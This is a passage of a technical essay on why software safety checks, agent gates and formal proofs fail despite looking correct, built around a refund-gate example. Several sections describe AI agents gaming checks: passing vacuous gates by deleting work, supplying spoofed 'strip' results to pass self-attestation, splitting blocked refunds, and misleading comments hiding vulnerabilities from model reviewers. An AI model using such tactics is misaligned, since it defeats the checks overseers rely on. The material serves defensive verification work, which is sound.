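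This scoring is crude because an alert about an unrelated problem counts the same as one about the vulnerability, which can make a tool look better or worse than it is. The result still shows that the presence or absence of alerts in a file is weak evidence about one particular defect, though not that the tools never find anything. Tang and colleagues also found parsing or timeout warnings in 79% of the Semgrep cases, even though every run ended with a success status. A developer who saw only that status could mistake a partial analysis for a complete one, much as Jeon's release gate passed with some of its checks missing.

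### How well language models read code

Language models now do much of this reading, and their accuracy depends heavily on which step they are doing. Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, wrote 480 questions about what happens when tests run in 12 Python projects, and took the correct answers from recordings of real runs. The models could browse the code but not execute it. The best of the five, GPT-5.4, answered 38% correctly overall. Its results on questions about a single test run varied widely:

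| What the model had to work out | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The route taken within one function | 70% |
| Which errors occur and what handles them | 64% |
| The route taken across several functions | 26% |
| Where each value was set and used | 7% |

That would make the refund gate's refusal branch one of the easier things to read correctly, while tracing its inputs and callers would be much harder. The scoring required an exact match, so a long answer with one wrong entry counted as a failure. But Taherkhani and colleagues examined 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and attributed only 7% to formatting or near misses. Later models may do better.

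Models also struggle to find inputs that follow long routes through a program. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave 14 models a recorded route and asked for an input that would follow it, which is the same task as finding an input that makes a check fire. The routes had 103 branch statements on average. The best model, o4-mini, succeeded on 65.6% of them, but on most route lengths above 50 branches even the strongest models succeeded less than 40% of the time. The task is much easier for a check with two or three branches, at least if the reader ignores the code that calls it.

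Judging whether a guard protects an operation is closer to what structural verification requires. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, tested this on memory errors in C and C++. They gave the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, both running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, access to each project's full source code. On functions that might release the same memory twice, Claude Code was right in 92% of the cases it flagged but found 21% of the real defects. On functions that might use memory after releasing it, Codex was right in 93% of the cases it flagged and found 32% of the real defects.

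Zhao and colleagues attribute these misses to the models accepting a plausible reason as proof. In one Linux Bluetooth function, both agents and the plain model judged the code safe in all three of their runs because the last step only released a lock. They missed that an earlier call could already have made the object invalid. The researchers built a system in which the model only helps identify the relevant facts, and a separate program checks whether a guard covers each dangerous operation. With Claude Code, this raised the share of double-release defects found from 21% to 41%. A human reviewer could likewise name the line that protects each payment and leave the question open if there isn't one.

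General code review gives similar results. Pereira and colleagues tested nine automated reviewers on 174 code changes from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known defect. They had first used a model to remove defects that a reviewer could not infer from the code. The best systems still found only about a third, and the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in other ways. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a gate is defective, a clean report from a reviewer that catches a third of defects should lower that estimate only to about 7%. An eight-line gate is easier to review than a large change to Django, so 7% is probably pessimistic for the gate alone.

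Results on synthetic code can greatly overstate how well models find defects in real code. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of defects found with the share of reports that are correct. The score was 0.847 on synthetic code and 0.066 on real code changes.

Labels and comments can also influence a model's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models extra information with the code, such as a note that an earlier analysis had marked a function safe, and all eight were susceptible. It also describes an experiment in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. But a third study, with 100 samples, found that deceptive comments had no significant effect on leading models. A cautious developer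 would still remove any comment such as "blocks all unapproved refunds" before asking a model whether the gate does so.

The study most relevant to the batch-refund defect is by Duarte and colleagues, who collected 30 published vulnerabilities involving a missing or wrong access check from 25 web applications. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them. A language-model agent that received the code and a general instruction to audit it found 3. The agent was allowed 200 steps but used 59 on average, and 24 of the 30 runs ended because it judged the job finished.

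The researchers then gave the same model a procedure. Their system listed every route in the application, and for each one the model wrote down what the code should guarantee and tried to describe a request that would break that guarantee. The model found 19 of the 30 vulnerabilities this way, and in 17 of those cases it correctly stopped reporting the defect once it read the repaired code. A second model checked the system's reports and confirmed 51% of them, so a person would still have had many false alarms to sort through. Of the 11 missed vulnerabilities, 3 were on routes absent from the system's list and 8 were on routes the first model had read and misjudged.

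A developer who reads the refund gate's code path to verify it should therefore record which routes to the payment service they examined. If the record lists `issue_refund` but not `issue_batch`, another developer can spot the gap without repeating the analysis.

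## When does a correct-looking code path fail in use?

A record of the examined routes makes an omission like `issue_batch` easier to spot, but the gate can still fail on a recorded route. Any of the six conditions of a working check can fail even when the check's own code looks correct, and developers have published real cases of each.

Most of these cases come from two 2026 accounts. *Bounded Loops* covers its authors' own catalogue of 69 agent tasks and their gates. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analyses 22 incidents in the author's own personal-assistant agent. The agent's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks kept passing during most of the incidents, and people noticed about 70% of the failures by reading its output. Wu's study includes only failures that went unnoticed for a while, so it can't show how often tests catch a fault, but it explains in detail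 how checks that looked fine ended up doing nothing.

### Checks that never run

A check can have a caller and still never run because an earlier step always ends the run first. The build pipeline in *Bounded Loops* ran its tests before its type checker, a tool that looks for values of the wrong kind in the code. The test step failed and ended the job, so the type checker had never run, and the errors it would have found stayed in the code. Someone reading the pipeline's configuration would have seen a type-checking step in a sensible place.

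Sometimes the missing caller is outside the code. Wu describes a daily analysis job that the developers had written, tested, registered and deployed, but that never ran because nobody had added it to the operating system's schedule. Three small bugs hid the omission. A pre-release checker searched for only one of two possible warning messages. The script that installed the schedule ignored its own exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The script also checked whether the number of scheduled jobs was too low instead of whether it was exactly right, so it could report success for a schedule the system had rejected. The job also left no log to examine, because it never started.

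A program can also run something under the check's name without running the check. In Wu's system, each governance check was an entry in a configuration file, and a separate program read the code from one field of the entry and executed it. In 67 of the checks, the code was in a field with a different name. A line such as this one has the same effect:

```python
exec(check.get("code", ""))
```

If the entry has no field called `code`, Python executes an empty string, which does nothing and raises no error. All 67 checks passed this way for months. A reviewer who opened any of them would have found a plausible test. The developers discovered the problem only when they deliberately broke the rule a new check was supposed to enforce, and the check did not fire.

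A check can also fail because of when it runs. Every task in *Bounded Loops* declared a maximum running time, but the program checked the elapsed time against it only before each attempt. One task with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, until an unrelated default setting stopped it. Someone following the code path would have found a correct comparison with the correct number, and would have seen the defect only by asking what happens during an attempt, when the program doesn't check the time.

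Because the time limit never fired, nobody had noticed that most of its declared values were too short to be usable. Of the 69 tasks, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. The demonstration program used in testing took about 0.4 seconds per attempt, so it never came near the limit. With real agents, the median attempt took 48.3 seconds. Enforcing the limit as written would have stopped nearly every real run partway through.

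### Inputs that mean something else

The refund gate has a third defect, in addition to the error branch that fails open and the batch route that bypasses it. The shop's ledger stores at most 400 dollars per line and splits larger refunds across several lines, but `ledger.lookup` returns only the first line. An unapproved 900-dollar refund becomes lines of 400, 400 and 100 dollars, so the gate receives 400, compares it with 500 and returns ALLOW. Execution can never reach `return BLOCK` because the first line never exceeds 400 dollars.

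The line `if amount > 500 and not request.approved` still matches the shop's policy, but `amount` doesn't hold the amount of the refund. Even a reader who opens `ledger.lookup` and sees that it returns the first ledger line may not know that there can be a second, because the code that splits refunds is elsewhere.

The 200 validation scenarios could not have revealed this, since a refund of 180 dollars fits on one line. If a symbolic execution tool's model of the ledger allowed the lookup to return any number, the tool would report that the refusal branch is reachable. If the developers tested a 600-dollar refund with a stand-in ledger that returns 600, the gate would fire and the test would pass, even though the same refund would go out unapproved with the real ledger.

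The obvious repair is to add up the lines, but this can introduce a new defect. In Python, the sum of an empty list is 0, so an order with no ledger lines would look like a refund of nothing and the gate would allow it. The repaired lookup therefore needs to handle that case separately:

```python
lines = ledger.lines(request.order_id)
if not lines:
    return BLOCK
amount = sum(line.amount for line in lines)
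```

ConnectOnion's *Every test was green and the feature had never worked once* is a developer's account of a misleading stand-in. The feature runs a private browser whose traffic must all pass through a gateway. Before the browser opens any page, a check sends it to an address that the gateway must refuse, then confirms that the refusal came from the gateway. The code looked for status 502, which means a gateway could not get a valid response from the next server. The real gateway sends 403, "forbidden", because it rejects that kind of address by policy before looking it up.

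The gateway's refusal also had an empty body, which makes Chromium raise an error instead of returning a response. The check treated every error as a failure, so it would have refused to start any real browser. But the tests used only a fake browser, which returned a normal response with status 502. The developers had written the same wrong assumption into both the check and its tests.

Another part of the same check counted connections that had bypassed the gateway, and passed if there were none. It would therefore also pass if the browser had never attempted a connection. When the developers replaced all the connection attempts with a function that did nothing, the check still passed. It now also requires the gateway's request count to have risen.

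A similar ambiguity prolonged the longest incident in Wu's study, a backup that failed for 60 days. The operating system was denying both the scheduled jobs and the developers' diagnostic tools access to the external disk. The tools returned empty output, which the diagnosis program recorded as normal. The developers tested and rejected six explanations before they found the denials in the operating system's log.

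A check can also fail because its input is out of date. *Bounded Loops* includes a check meant to stop an agent after several attempts in a row that change nothing. For each attempt, the program compared the agent's files with a copy taken at the start of the run, and it never updated that copy. Once the agent had changed a file, every later attempt appeared to change something, so the check could not fire.

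The most troubling failures occur when the party being judged supplies the check's input. *Bounded Loops* calls this *self-attestation*. Its software required every passing verdict to include a written reason, and tested for an empty one by calling the text's own `strip` method, which removes surrounding spaces. In Python, an object can replace that method with its own version. The auditors supplied an empty reason whose `strip` returned "looks-fine", and the verdict passed. Hill's verifier had a related weakness, because whoever replaced the evidence file could also update the hash meant to protect it. The refund gate would have a similar weakness if it took the amount from the agent's request instead of the ledger.

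### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A check can run on accurate inputs and still apply the wrong test, as Xu's blank-output detector did when it looked for a nearly uniform colour. *Bounded Loops* formally defines one common form of this mistake. Suppose a gate accepts an agent's work whenever a condition *P* holds. The gate is *vacuous* if *P*(∅) is true, where ∅ means missing or empty work. An agent can pass such a gate on its first attempt by deleting everything.

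Reading a vacuous gate line by line is unlikely to reveal the problem. Both requirements in the gate for the accounts task were correct, but the gate accepted an empty ledger because neither required the ledger to contain anything. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but no code enforced that.

A gate can also end up with nothing to check because its own search misses the input. One gate in the catalogue was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a reference list of law reports, then checked every citation that matched the pattern. When tested with an invented case, "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", the gate let it through. The abbreviation was not on the list, so the search did not recognise the text as a citation. Invented citations are especially likely to name a report that isn't on the list, so the gate was weakest against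 the citations it was meant to catch.

The 47 gate defects that *Bounded Loops* attributes to vacuity were all in code that had passed review and shipped. The study's own breakdown doesn't support that attribution:

| What the defective gate did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Accepted bad work | 20 |
| Still accepted bad work after a partial repair | 14 |
| Returned "could not judge" when it should have rejected | 11 |
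| Rejected good work | 2 |

A gate that rejects good work is too strict, which is the opposite problem. The 11 gates that returned "could not judge" did not pass anything either. At most 34 of the defects can therefore fit the definition. The larger number is still useful as a count of human-reviewed gates that did not work as intended.

The authors then searched their own test suite for the same mistake and found it in 14 of 2,811 test functions. Three of the 14 were security tests, which still passed after the authors had removed every tool that the tests were supposed to examine. The mistake takes two forms:

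```python
for tool in tools:
    assert not takes_file_path(tool)

bad = [tool for tool in tools if takes_file_path(tool)]
assert not bad
```

If `tools` is empty, the loop never runs its assertion, and the list `bad` is empty too. The second form is harder to notice because its assertion always runs. The first scanner written to find this mistake caught only the loop form. It missed the second form in a test written earlier that day by someone who had spent the day fixing the same mistake elsewhere.

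The usual repair is to require that the work exists before testing its properties. For the accounts task, the authors also required every original transaction to remain, which catches an agent that deletes only the awkward ones. An existence check can still pass worthless work, as when one gate accepted an operations manual with seven required headings and no text under them. The authors repaired that gate but not three similar ones, so a data-processing agreement with empty clauses continued to pass.

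After the repairs, the gates rejected all 209 damaged items in the original collection, but those items had guided the repairs. A later test used 60 items with a new kind of damage, which kept their structure but removed their content. The unchanged gates accepted 14 of them (23%). The earlier perfect score showed only that the gates could handle the kinds of damage their developers had already thought of.

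These numbers don't show how common such defects are elsewhere. The same project produced the tasks, the gates and most of the damaged items, and the lead author founded the company that develops the software. The authors also had two outside AI auditors examine the code, and they found the self-attestation defects. The damaged items could not have revealed those defects because they altered only the agent's work. The individual cases are more persuasive than the rates because readers can trace how an empty ledger passes.

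### Faults in the refusal branch

A refusal branch that has never run can contain ordinary mistakes. Python looks up most names only when execution reaches them, so if someone had typed `BLOKC` instead of `BLOCK` in the refund gate, all 200 validation scenarios would still have passed. The first large refund to reach that line would cause an error and go unpaid. But if a later developer had wrapped the call to the gate in code that ignores errors, the refund could be paid anyway.

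Error-handling code has a long record of failing in use. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five large data systems, including Cassandra and HBase. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software correctly signalled an error it should have survived, then handled it badly. In 35% of these catastrophic failures, the mistake was trivial, such as a handler that was empty, only wrote a log message or contained a "TODO" note. In another 23%, the handling was so wrong that running the code once or reviewing it more carefully would have exposed the mistake.

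That study partly supports reading the code. It turned the trivial mistakes into rules for a static checker, which in nine systems found 143 bugs and bad practices that developers then confirmed or fixed. But about a third of the catastrophic failures came from more complicated faults in error handling, which neither a simple rule nor a single test run would reliably have found.

Wu describes a more recent case in which an automated tool added a validation step to eight scripts. The step read a setting from the environment, but the tool did not import the module it needed. Each script therefore raised an error at that step, and a surrounding guard, designed to fail open, caught the error and skipped the validation. Every test still passed, because the scripts' syntax was valid and the syntax checker could not check the embedded Python. The same mistake had occurred in one script two days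 earlier, and the developers had fixed only that script.

Reading code can reveal faults that testing misses when those faults depend on the machine. Three test files in *Bounded Loops* began by checking whether either of two protection systems was available. Python skips the second part of an "or" when the first is true, and the first was always true on the authors' computers. Someone then removed the field that the second part used. The full test suite still passed on those computers, but on any other platform the files would have failed to load and their tests would have disappeared from the run. The type checker found the fault because it checks code even if that code never runs.

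### Refusals that have no effect

The code that calls a check has to interpret its result correctly. In Wu's system, a summary function counted the checks whose status was "fail". A check that crashed had the status "error", so the function left it out, and the audit printed "all invariants hold" even though many checks had not worked. Each check's status was accurate, but the fault was in the summary function, which someone reviewing the checks would have had no particular reason to open.

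A release test in *Bounded Loops* passed when the program it was testing crashed. The test saved the program's exit code but never checked it. It only checked that every item in one section of the output was on an expected list. The crashed program printed nothing, so there were no unexpected items to find.

The 84 damaged items in *Bounded Loops* also dropped out of the success rate because a result was misread. Its gates can pass work, reject it, or report "incapacity", meaning that the gate could not judge the work. When an agent produced an empty or malformed file, 24 of the checking programs returned incapacity even though they had already found the fault. The surrounding software treated incapacity as a problem with its own equipment and ended the run, so the agent never got a message telling it to fix the file.

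Under the repaired rule, if the gate can't read a file the agent was supposed to produce, it rejects the work and the agent can try again. If the gate can't read its own reference data, it reports incapacity, because the agent can't fix that.

People, like software, can ignore a refusal. One test in *Bounded Loops* required the program to notice a change to a file, but used the one filename that the program deliberately ignores. Another required a successful exit on a platform where the software correctly refuses to run. Both tests failed on every run on that platform, and the authors had come to ignore such failures. Because the tests always failed, they could not reveal a new fault any more than tests that always pass could.

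Wu also reports a nine-hour outage during which three alarms had no effect. A filter for quiet hours suppressed the messages, including those on the channel reserved for emergencies. A monitoring program logged a warning but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without checking that the service had come back.

Even when the caller obeys a refusal, the refusal has to leave the system in a safe state. The ConnectOnion check would have prevented unprotected connections only by keeping the browser from starting. A refused agent may also try another way to complete the task. If the refund gate worked as written and blocked a 900-dollar refund, the agent could submit two refunds of 450 dollars, each within the limit. Someone would have to decide whether the policy covers the total for an order. If it does, the gate needs a different test.

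Repeated attempts weaken a gate that makes occasional mistakes. *Bounded Loops* shows that if a gate wrongly accepts bad work with probability α on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in *m* attempts is 1 − (1 − α)^*m*. With α at 5% and ten attempts, this is about 40%. The formula assumes independent attempts. An agent that learns from each rejection could get bad work accepted more often than the formula predicts, while a deterministic gate will keep rejecting identical work however often the agent submits it.

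### Builds and settings that differ from the source

The program that runs is not always the one that a reviewer read. For languages such as C, a compiler translates the source into machine instructions and may remove code that it considers unnecessary. It can remove a safety check in the process:

```c
int limit = account->limit;
if (account == NULL)
    return REFUSE;
```

The first line reads a value from the memory that `account` points to. The next two refuse the request if `account` is a null pointer, which points to nothing. In C, reading through a null pointer is *undefined behaviour*, meaning that the language places no requirements on what the program does afterwards. The compiler may assume that this never happens. Since the first line has already read through `account`, the compiler can treat the null comparison as always false and delete the two lines that refuse the request.

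*SoK* (2018), a survey of tools for finding security faults in C and C++ programs, reports that the GCC compiler removed a null-pointer check from a Linux kernel driver, creating a vulnerability that let attackers gain extra privileges. The check was visible in the source, where it tested the right condition and responded correctly. A reader could have noticed that it came one line too late, but only by considering what the compiler was allowed to assume. The problem persists, and *CISB-Bench* (2026) is a new dataset of security bugs that compilers introduced.

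Programmers can also give the compiler such an assumption directly. *A Calculus for Unreachable Code* (2024) explains that marking one branch of an "if" as unreachable allows the compiler to remove the whole "if". If execution can in fact reach that branch, the compiler may produce any code. This is a particular danger for a check that has never fired, because a developer may see from the test records that its refusal branch has never run and mark it as unreachable to make the program faster, which could delete the protection.

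The compiler is working correctly in these cases. It preserves what the language defines as the program's behaviour, and a protection may fall outside that definition. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (2021) describes a function that overwrites a secret in memory before finishing. Nothing in the program reads that memory again, so most compilers treat the overwrite as unnecessary and remove it. The program still returns the same results, but the secret stays in memory.

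A successful test may not show that the check works in the shipped product either, because the test build can differ from the shipped one. *Compiler optimization and functional safety* (Tapp, 2021) describes a program with a variable that should only hold one of two values, and a defensive branch that reports an error if it holds anything else. When the compiler could determine that the program never assigned a third value, it removed the branch. The test program needed to set the variable from outside, so the compiler had to allow for other values and kept the branch. The test could therefore trigger a branch that the shipped product did not contain. Tapp, who works for LDRA, a company that sells verification tools, recommends examining the compiled code for the most critical systems. The example is easy to reproduce in principle, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

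A build setting can disable a whole class of checks at once. Languages such as Swift and Rust insert checks that stop a program if it tries to read beyond the end of an array. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) notes that developers who want more speed can disable these checks for an entire program with a build option such as `-Ounchecked`. The source code is the same either way. The paper's own tool removes only the checks it can prove will never fail, which keeps the protection as long as the proofs are correct.

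Python has a comparable option, `-O`, which removes `assert` statements. An `assert` statement stops the program when a condition is false. If the refund gate had enforced its limit with an `assert`, and only the shop ran Python with `-O`, the gate would have blocked large refunds on a developer's computer but allowed them in the shop, even though both ran the same source file.

A code path can also fail because of the machine it runs on. Wu's developers worked on Linux, but the agent ran on macOS, where the text-processing tool awk stops on certain malformed characters. One such character stopped the system's monitoring script for seven days. The script included an instruction to raise an alarm if it failed, but the older version of the command shell on macOS did not apply that instruction inside functions.

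In another incident, a program looked for a configuration file in three places, but the deployed system kept the file in a fourth. When the program didn't find it, it switched to a mode without filtering and recorded the change in a log that nobody read. It ran that way for five days. The unit tests had passed because the developers made the same wrong assumption about the file's location when they set up the test files.

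## Does a formal proof settle the matter?

Someone who reads the refund gate's code carefully could still miss the batch route or the split ledger lines. A machine-checked proof is stricter than an informal reading. The developer writes a mathematical model of the program and states the property it should have, and a tool called a verifier confirms that the property follows from the model. The verifier doesn't skip steps, but its result applies only to the model.

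For a safety check, the property usually has this form: in every state the model allows, if the trigger condition holds, the check refuses the action. For the refund gate, that could be:

```
for every request r in the model:
    amount(r) > 500 and not approved(r)  implies  refund_gate(r) = BLOCK
```

The words "for every" cover all the large refunds that the 200 scenarios left out. But this property concerns only the gate, so it could hold even if `issue_batch` pays refunds without calling the gate. A better property is that no run of the program sends an unapproved payment above 500 dollars. The proof would then fail because of `issue_batch`, and also because of the error branch if the model includes failed ledger lookups.

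### How the implication can be true of a useless gate

A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is never true, the statement holds whatever B is, and logicians call it *vacuously* true.

Suppose the developer models the ledger accurately, so that `ledger.lookup` returns a single line and no line exceeds 400 dollars. If `amount(r)` means the number that the lookup returns, it is never above 500, and the implication holds for every request in the model. It would also hold for this gate:

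```python
def refund_gate(request):
    return ALLOW
```

The verifier would report success for a gate that cannot refuse anything. If `amount(r)` instead means the full refund, the proof fails for the original gate. An unapproved 900-dollar refund is a counterexample, because the gate receives 400 and returns ALLOW. The two properties are written identically, and both look like the shop's policy.

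### What hardware engineers found

Engineers who verify chip designs ran into this problem in the 1990s. They use *model checking*, in which a program examines every state that a model of the design can reach. The standard example, given in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) by Kupferman and Vardi, is the property that every request is eventually followed by a grant:

AG(*req* → AF *grant*)

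AG means "at every point on every possible run", and AF means "eventually, on every possible run". A design in which nothing ever sends a request satisfies this property vacuously.

Beer and colleagues reported in 1997 that, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment. The figure comes from one group's experience with first runs, so it doesn't measure how many vacuous proofs remain in finished products. But without checking for vacuity, engineers would have counted all of those formulas as successes.

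Beer and colleagues also described an automatic way to find vacuous passes for a limited class of formulas. When a pass was not vacuous, their method could produce an "interesting witness", a run of the model that satisfies the property and contains a request. Kupferman and Vardi extended both the detection and the witnesses to CTL*, a much more expressive logic.

A witness is particularly useful for a check that has never fired, because it shows that the trigger condition can occur in the model and provides a test case. For the refund gate, the witness might be an unapproved request for 600 dollars.

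### Changing the proof to see whether it fails

The standard remedy is to change something that ought to matter and confirm that the proof then fails. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if someone made them stronger. The refund property becomes stronger if the developer replaces its conclusion with something impossible:

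```
amount(r) > 500 and not approved(r)  implies  false
```

If the verifier accepts this version, the model contains no unapproved request above 500 dollars. The developer can also change the model, for example by swapping in the gate that always returns ALLOW. If the original property still passes, the proof never depended on the refusal. The developer can check a validation suite in the same way, by deleting refusal statements from the real program and rerunning its tests.

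Some vacuous results don't indicate a defect. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some of them meaningless. For example, the shop might check for negative refunds even though an earlier step makes them impossible, so its designers would expect a vacuous proof. The validation report should then state that the trigger condition cannot occur in the model, rather than that the check works.

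These methods also can't detect a model that leaves out only some of the hazardous states. If the model's ledger never fails and always returns the full refund, the proof passes every vacuity test even though it doesn't cover a ledger timeout.

### An allowlist for an empty list

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, describe a vacuous proof that passed a check designed to catch vacuity. They verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. Their proof assumes only that the AI returns some action of the permitted types, and it shows that the framework applies its policy to every such action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an allowlist, and take only a limited number of steps.

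The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and has two levels. At the abstract level, a simplified model starts in a safe state and every step keeps it safe, as in Ferrando's theorem. At the detailed level, every step of the framework's model corresponds to a step of the simplified one and has a matching effect on the outside world. So the detailed model never produces an effect that the policy forbids.

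Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, so Moon and Varshney added three automatic checks on the results:

- The Dafny code has to parse and have consistent types.
- Verification has to fail after the pipeline removes most of the proof's *invariant*, the set of facts that stay true at every step, and empties the supporting arguments.
- Verification has to fail after a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof.

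They ran this pipeline on two agent programs, once with the program's code hidden from the model when it wrote the safety property and once with the code visible. The second agent looks up documents and may open only those on an allowed list. The template for the safety property had no field for documents, but it had `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

Without access to the code, the model recorded each opened document as a tool call, so the allowlist property did restrict the documents. With access to the code, it recognised that documents and tool calls were different things and left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step. The list was therefore always empty, and this property was true in every state the program could reach:

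```
every call in tool_calls is in allowed_tools
```

Nothing in the proved policy then restricted which documents the agent could open. The proof and all three automatic checks still succeeded.

Those checks changed the part of the proof that tracks things like the step count and the agent's history, which made verification fail whether or not the allowlist property was vacuous. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues write in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* that vacuity checking is meant to ensure that every element of a specification played a role in the result. Damaging the whole proof at once can't establish that. A developer could have found the problem by strengthening only the allowlist clause, to require that `tool_calls` is empty, and seeing that the proof still passed. Moon and Varshney similarly propose confirming, before the final proof, that each protected list can contain something.

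The failure occurred only in the comparison run with the code available, not in the configuration that Moon and Varshney recommend. Four runs on a framework with four types of action also can't show how common such failures are. But the proof passed a machine check despite having no relevant content, and a developer who saw only the results would have had no reason to doubt it.

Moon and Varshney had a proof but still tested the compiled program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones. The proof covers a model of the framework rather than the running Python, so the tests provided evidence beyond the proof.

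### Monitors on NASA drones

NASA writes monitors for experimental vehicles in Copilot, a language unrelated to the coding assistants of that name. A monitor reads values such as temperature or position and calls a function when a condition holds. In Copilot, "trigger" means this function, not the trigger condition, and calling it is equivalent to a safety check firing.

Copilot translates each monitor into C, and a mistake in the translation could make the monitor fail in flight. Scott, Perez and colleagues built CopilotVerifier to prove that the C code behaves like the original monitor (*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, 2025). They use "verified" to mean that the code matches the monitor, and "validated" to mean that the monitor enforces the property its designers intended.

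One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on below 18°C and off above 21°C. CopilotVerifier first proves that the monitor and the C program start with the same five temperatures. It then assumes they agree at an arbitrary moment and proves that they call the same functions with the same values and still agree one step later. This second part consists of 44 smaller proofs: ten about the stored temperatures, thirty about staying within the array that holds them, and four about the calls.

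The tool found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, while the original language gave it as 0. Others involved unsafe use of memory, and Scott and colleagues think random testing would probably have missed some of those.

An equivalence proof can't show that a monitor is useful, though. The thermostat's sensor can't report temperatures below −50°C. If someone had mistakenly written −60 instead of 18, neither the monitor nor the C program would ever turn the heating on. They would still match, so the proof would succeed.

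A team at NASA's Langley Research Center used Copilot monitors on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying them, the researchers combined three kinds of evidence:

- CopilotVerifier's proof that the C code matched the monitors.
- Randomised tests and memory measurements, which indicated that the monitors used limited time and memory.
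- Randomised tests for crashes and exceptions.

The proof also leaves users to check the functions that respond to an alarm. It replaces those functions with stand-ins that only record the call, so it can't show that the real ones do anything useful. It assumes that the real ones don't corrupt the monitor's memory.

CopilotVerifier also examines code that the Clang compiler has produced without optimisation, because at higher settings Clang can replace a one-element array with a single variable, which the tool cannot match to the original monitor. Users may compile the flight version with optimisation, but they then have to trust Clang to preserve the monitor's behaviour.

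### When the analysis stops too early

A verifier or analyser can also report no problem because it never reached the dangerous operation. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) encountered this while sorting warnings about Android kernel drivers, the code that connects the operating system to devices. Their system, EVIDENT, is designed to discard false alarms without discarding real bugs.

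Analysing a whole kernel precisely is impractical, so EVIDENT has a language model write a *harness*, a small C program that sets up the conditions needed to run the suspicious code. An analyser called Eva then determines whether the reported error can occur in the harness. Its analysis covers every possible run of the harness, but not of the whole kernel.

One harness contained a data structure with the wrong layout, so the driver read a field beyond the end of the structure, and Eva correctly reported an invalid access. Eva had no valid state from which to continue, so it never analysed the operation named in the original warning. The analysis finished normally, with no alarm at that operation. Someone looking only for an alarm there would have concluded that the operation was safe.

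A harness can also exclude the dangerous inputs. A real audio driver rejects any 64-bit value above 16, then stores the value in a 32-bit variable and uses it to limit a loop. The number −4,294,967,279 passes the check but becomes 17 when the program discards the upper bits, so the loop writes past the end of a 16-element array. If the language model had restricted the harness to inputs between 0 and 16, Eva would have proved the harness safe while the driver remained vulnerable. An earlier language-model filter and a manual review had both missed this bug.

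EVIDENT therefore examines each harness before accepting Eva's result. It checks that numeric inputs keep their full range, that Eva reaches the reported operation, and that the harness doesn't skip an intermediate step. If a harness fails and the language model can't repair it, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. Across four language models, it discarded 49% to 64% of the false alarms and none of the bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision itself, it discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the method. Its accuracy was still 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher than EVIDENT's, because it also discarded more false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts discarding a bug as no worse than keeping a false alarm.

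Zero missed bugs out of 40 is encouraging, but by the zero-event formula, the miss rate for similar warnings could still be as high as about 7%. EVIDENT's checks are also incomplete. For example, they can confirm that Eva reached each reported step, but not that a single run passes through all of them in order.

The same precaution applies to the refund gate. If a tool finds no unapproved payment above 500 dollars, the developer should check whether the tool reached `payments.send` while considering inputs that included unapproved refunds above that amount.

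### Bugs in verified systems

Some of the best evidence on where proofs leave gaps comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers keep copies of the same data. The developers of each had machine-checked proofs that the copies stay consistent. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed the code and tested the systems with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

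| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proven part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that each request would run exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |

The researchers searched for more than eight months, and none of the bugs they found was in the proven protocols. Mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs, so the proofs appear to have worked very well for the part they covered.

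The Verdi crash is typical of the rest. The server's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a complete request, but the network can deliver a request in several parts. The code that relied on such assumptions was usually a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that concentrates on this code and can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

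The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to give reliable proportions. The researchers also focused on source code and specifications, so they may have underestimated problems elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Still, the results suggest that developers of a proven check should mostly test its connections to everything else.

### What a proof of the refund gate would leave open

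A sound proof covers much the same conditions as a careful reading of the code, but without a reader's mistakes. Each result still depends on assumptions, and for some of the six conditions the assumptions do most of the work:

| Condition | What a proof can establish | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
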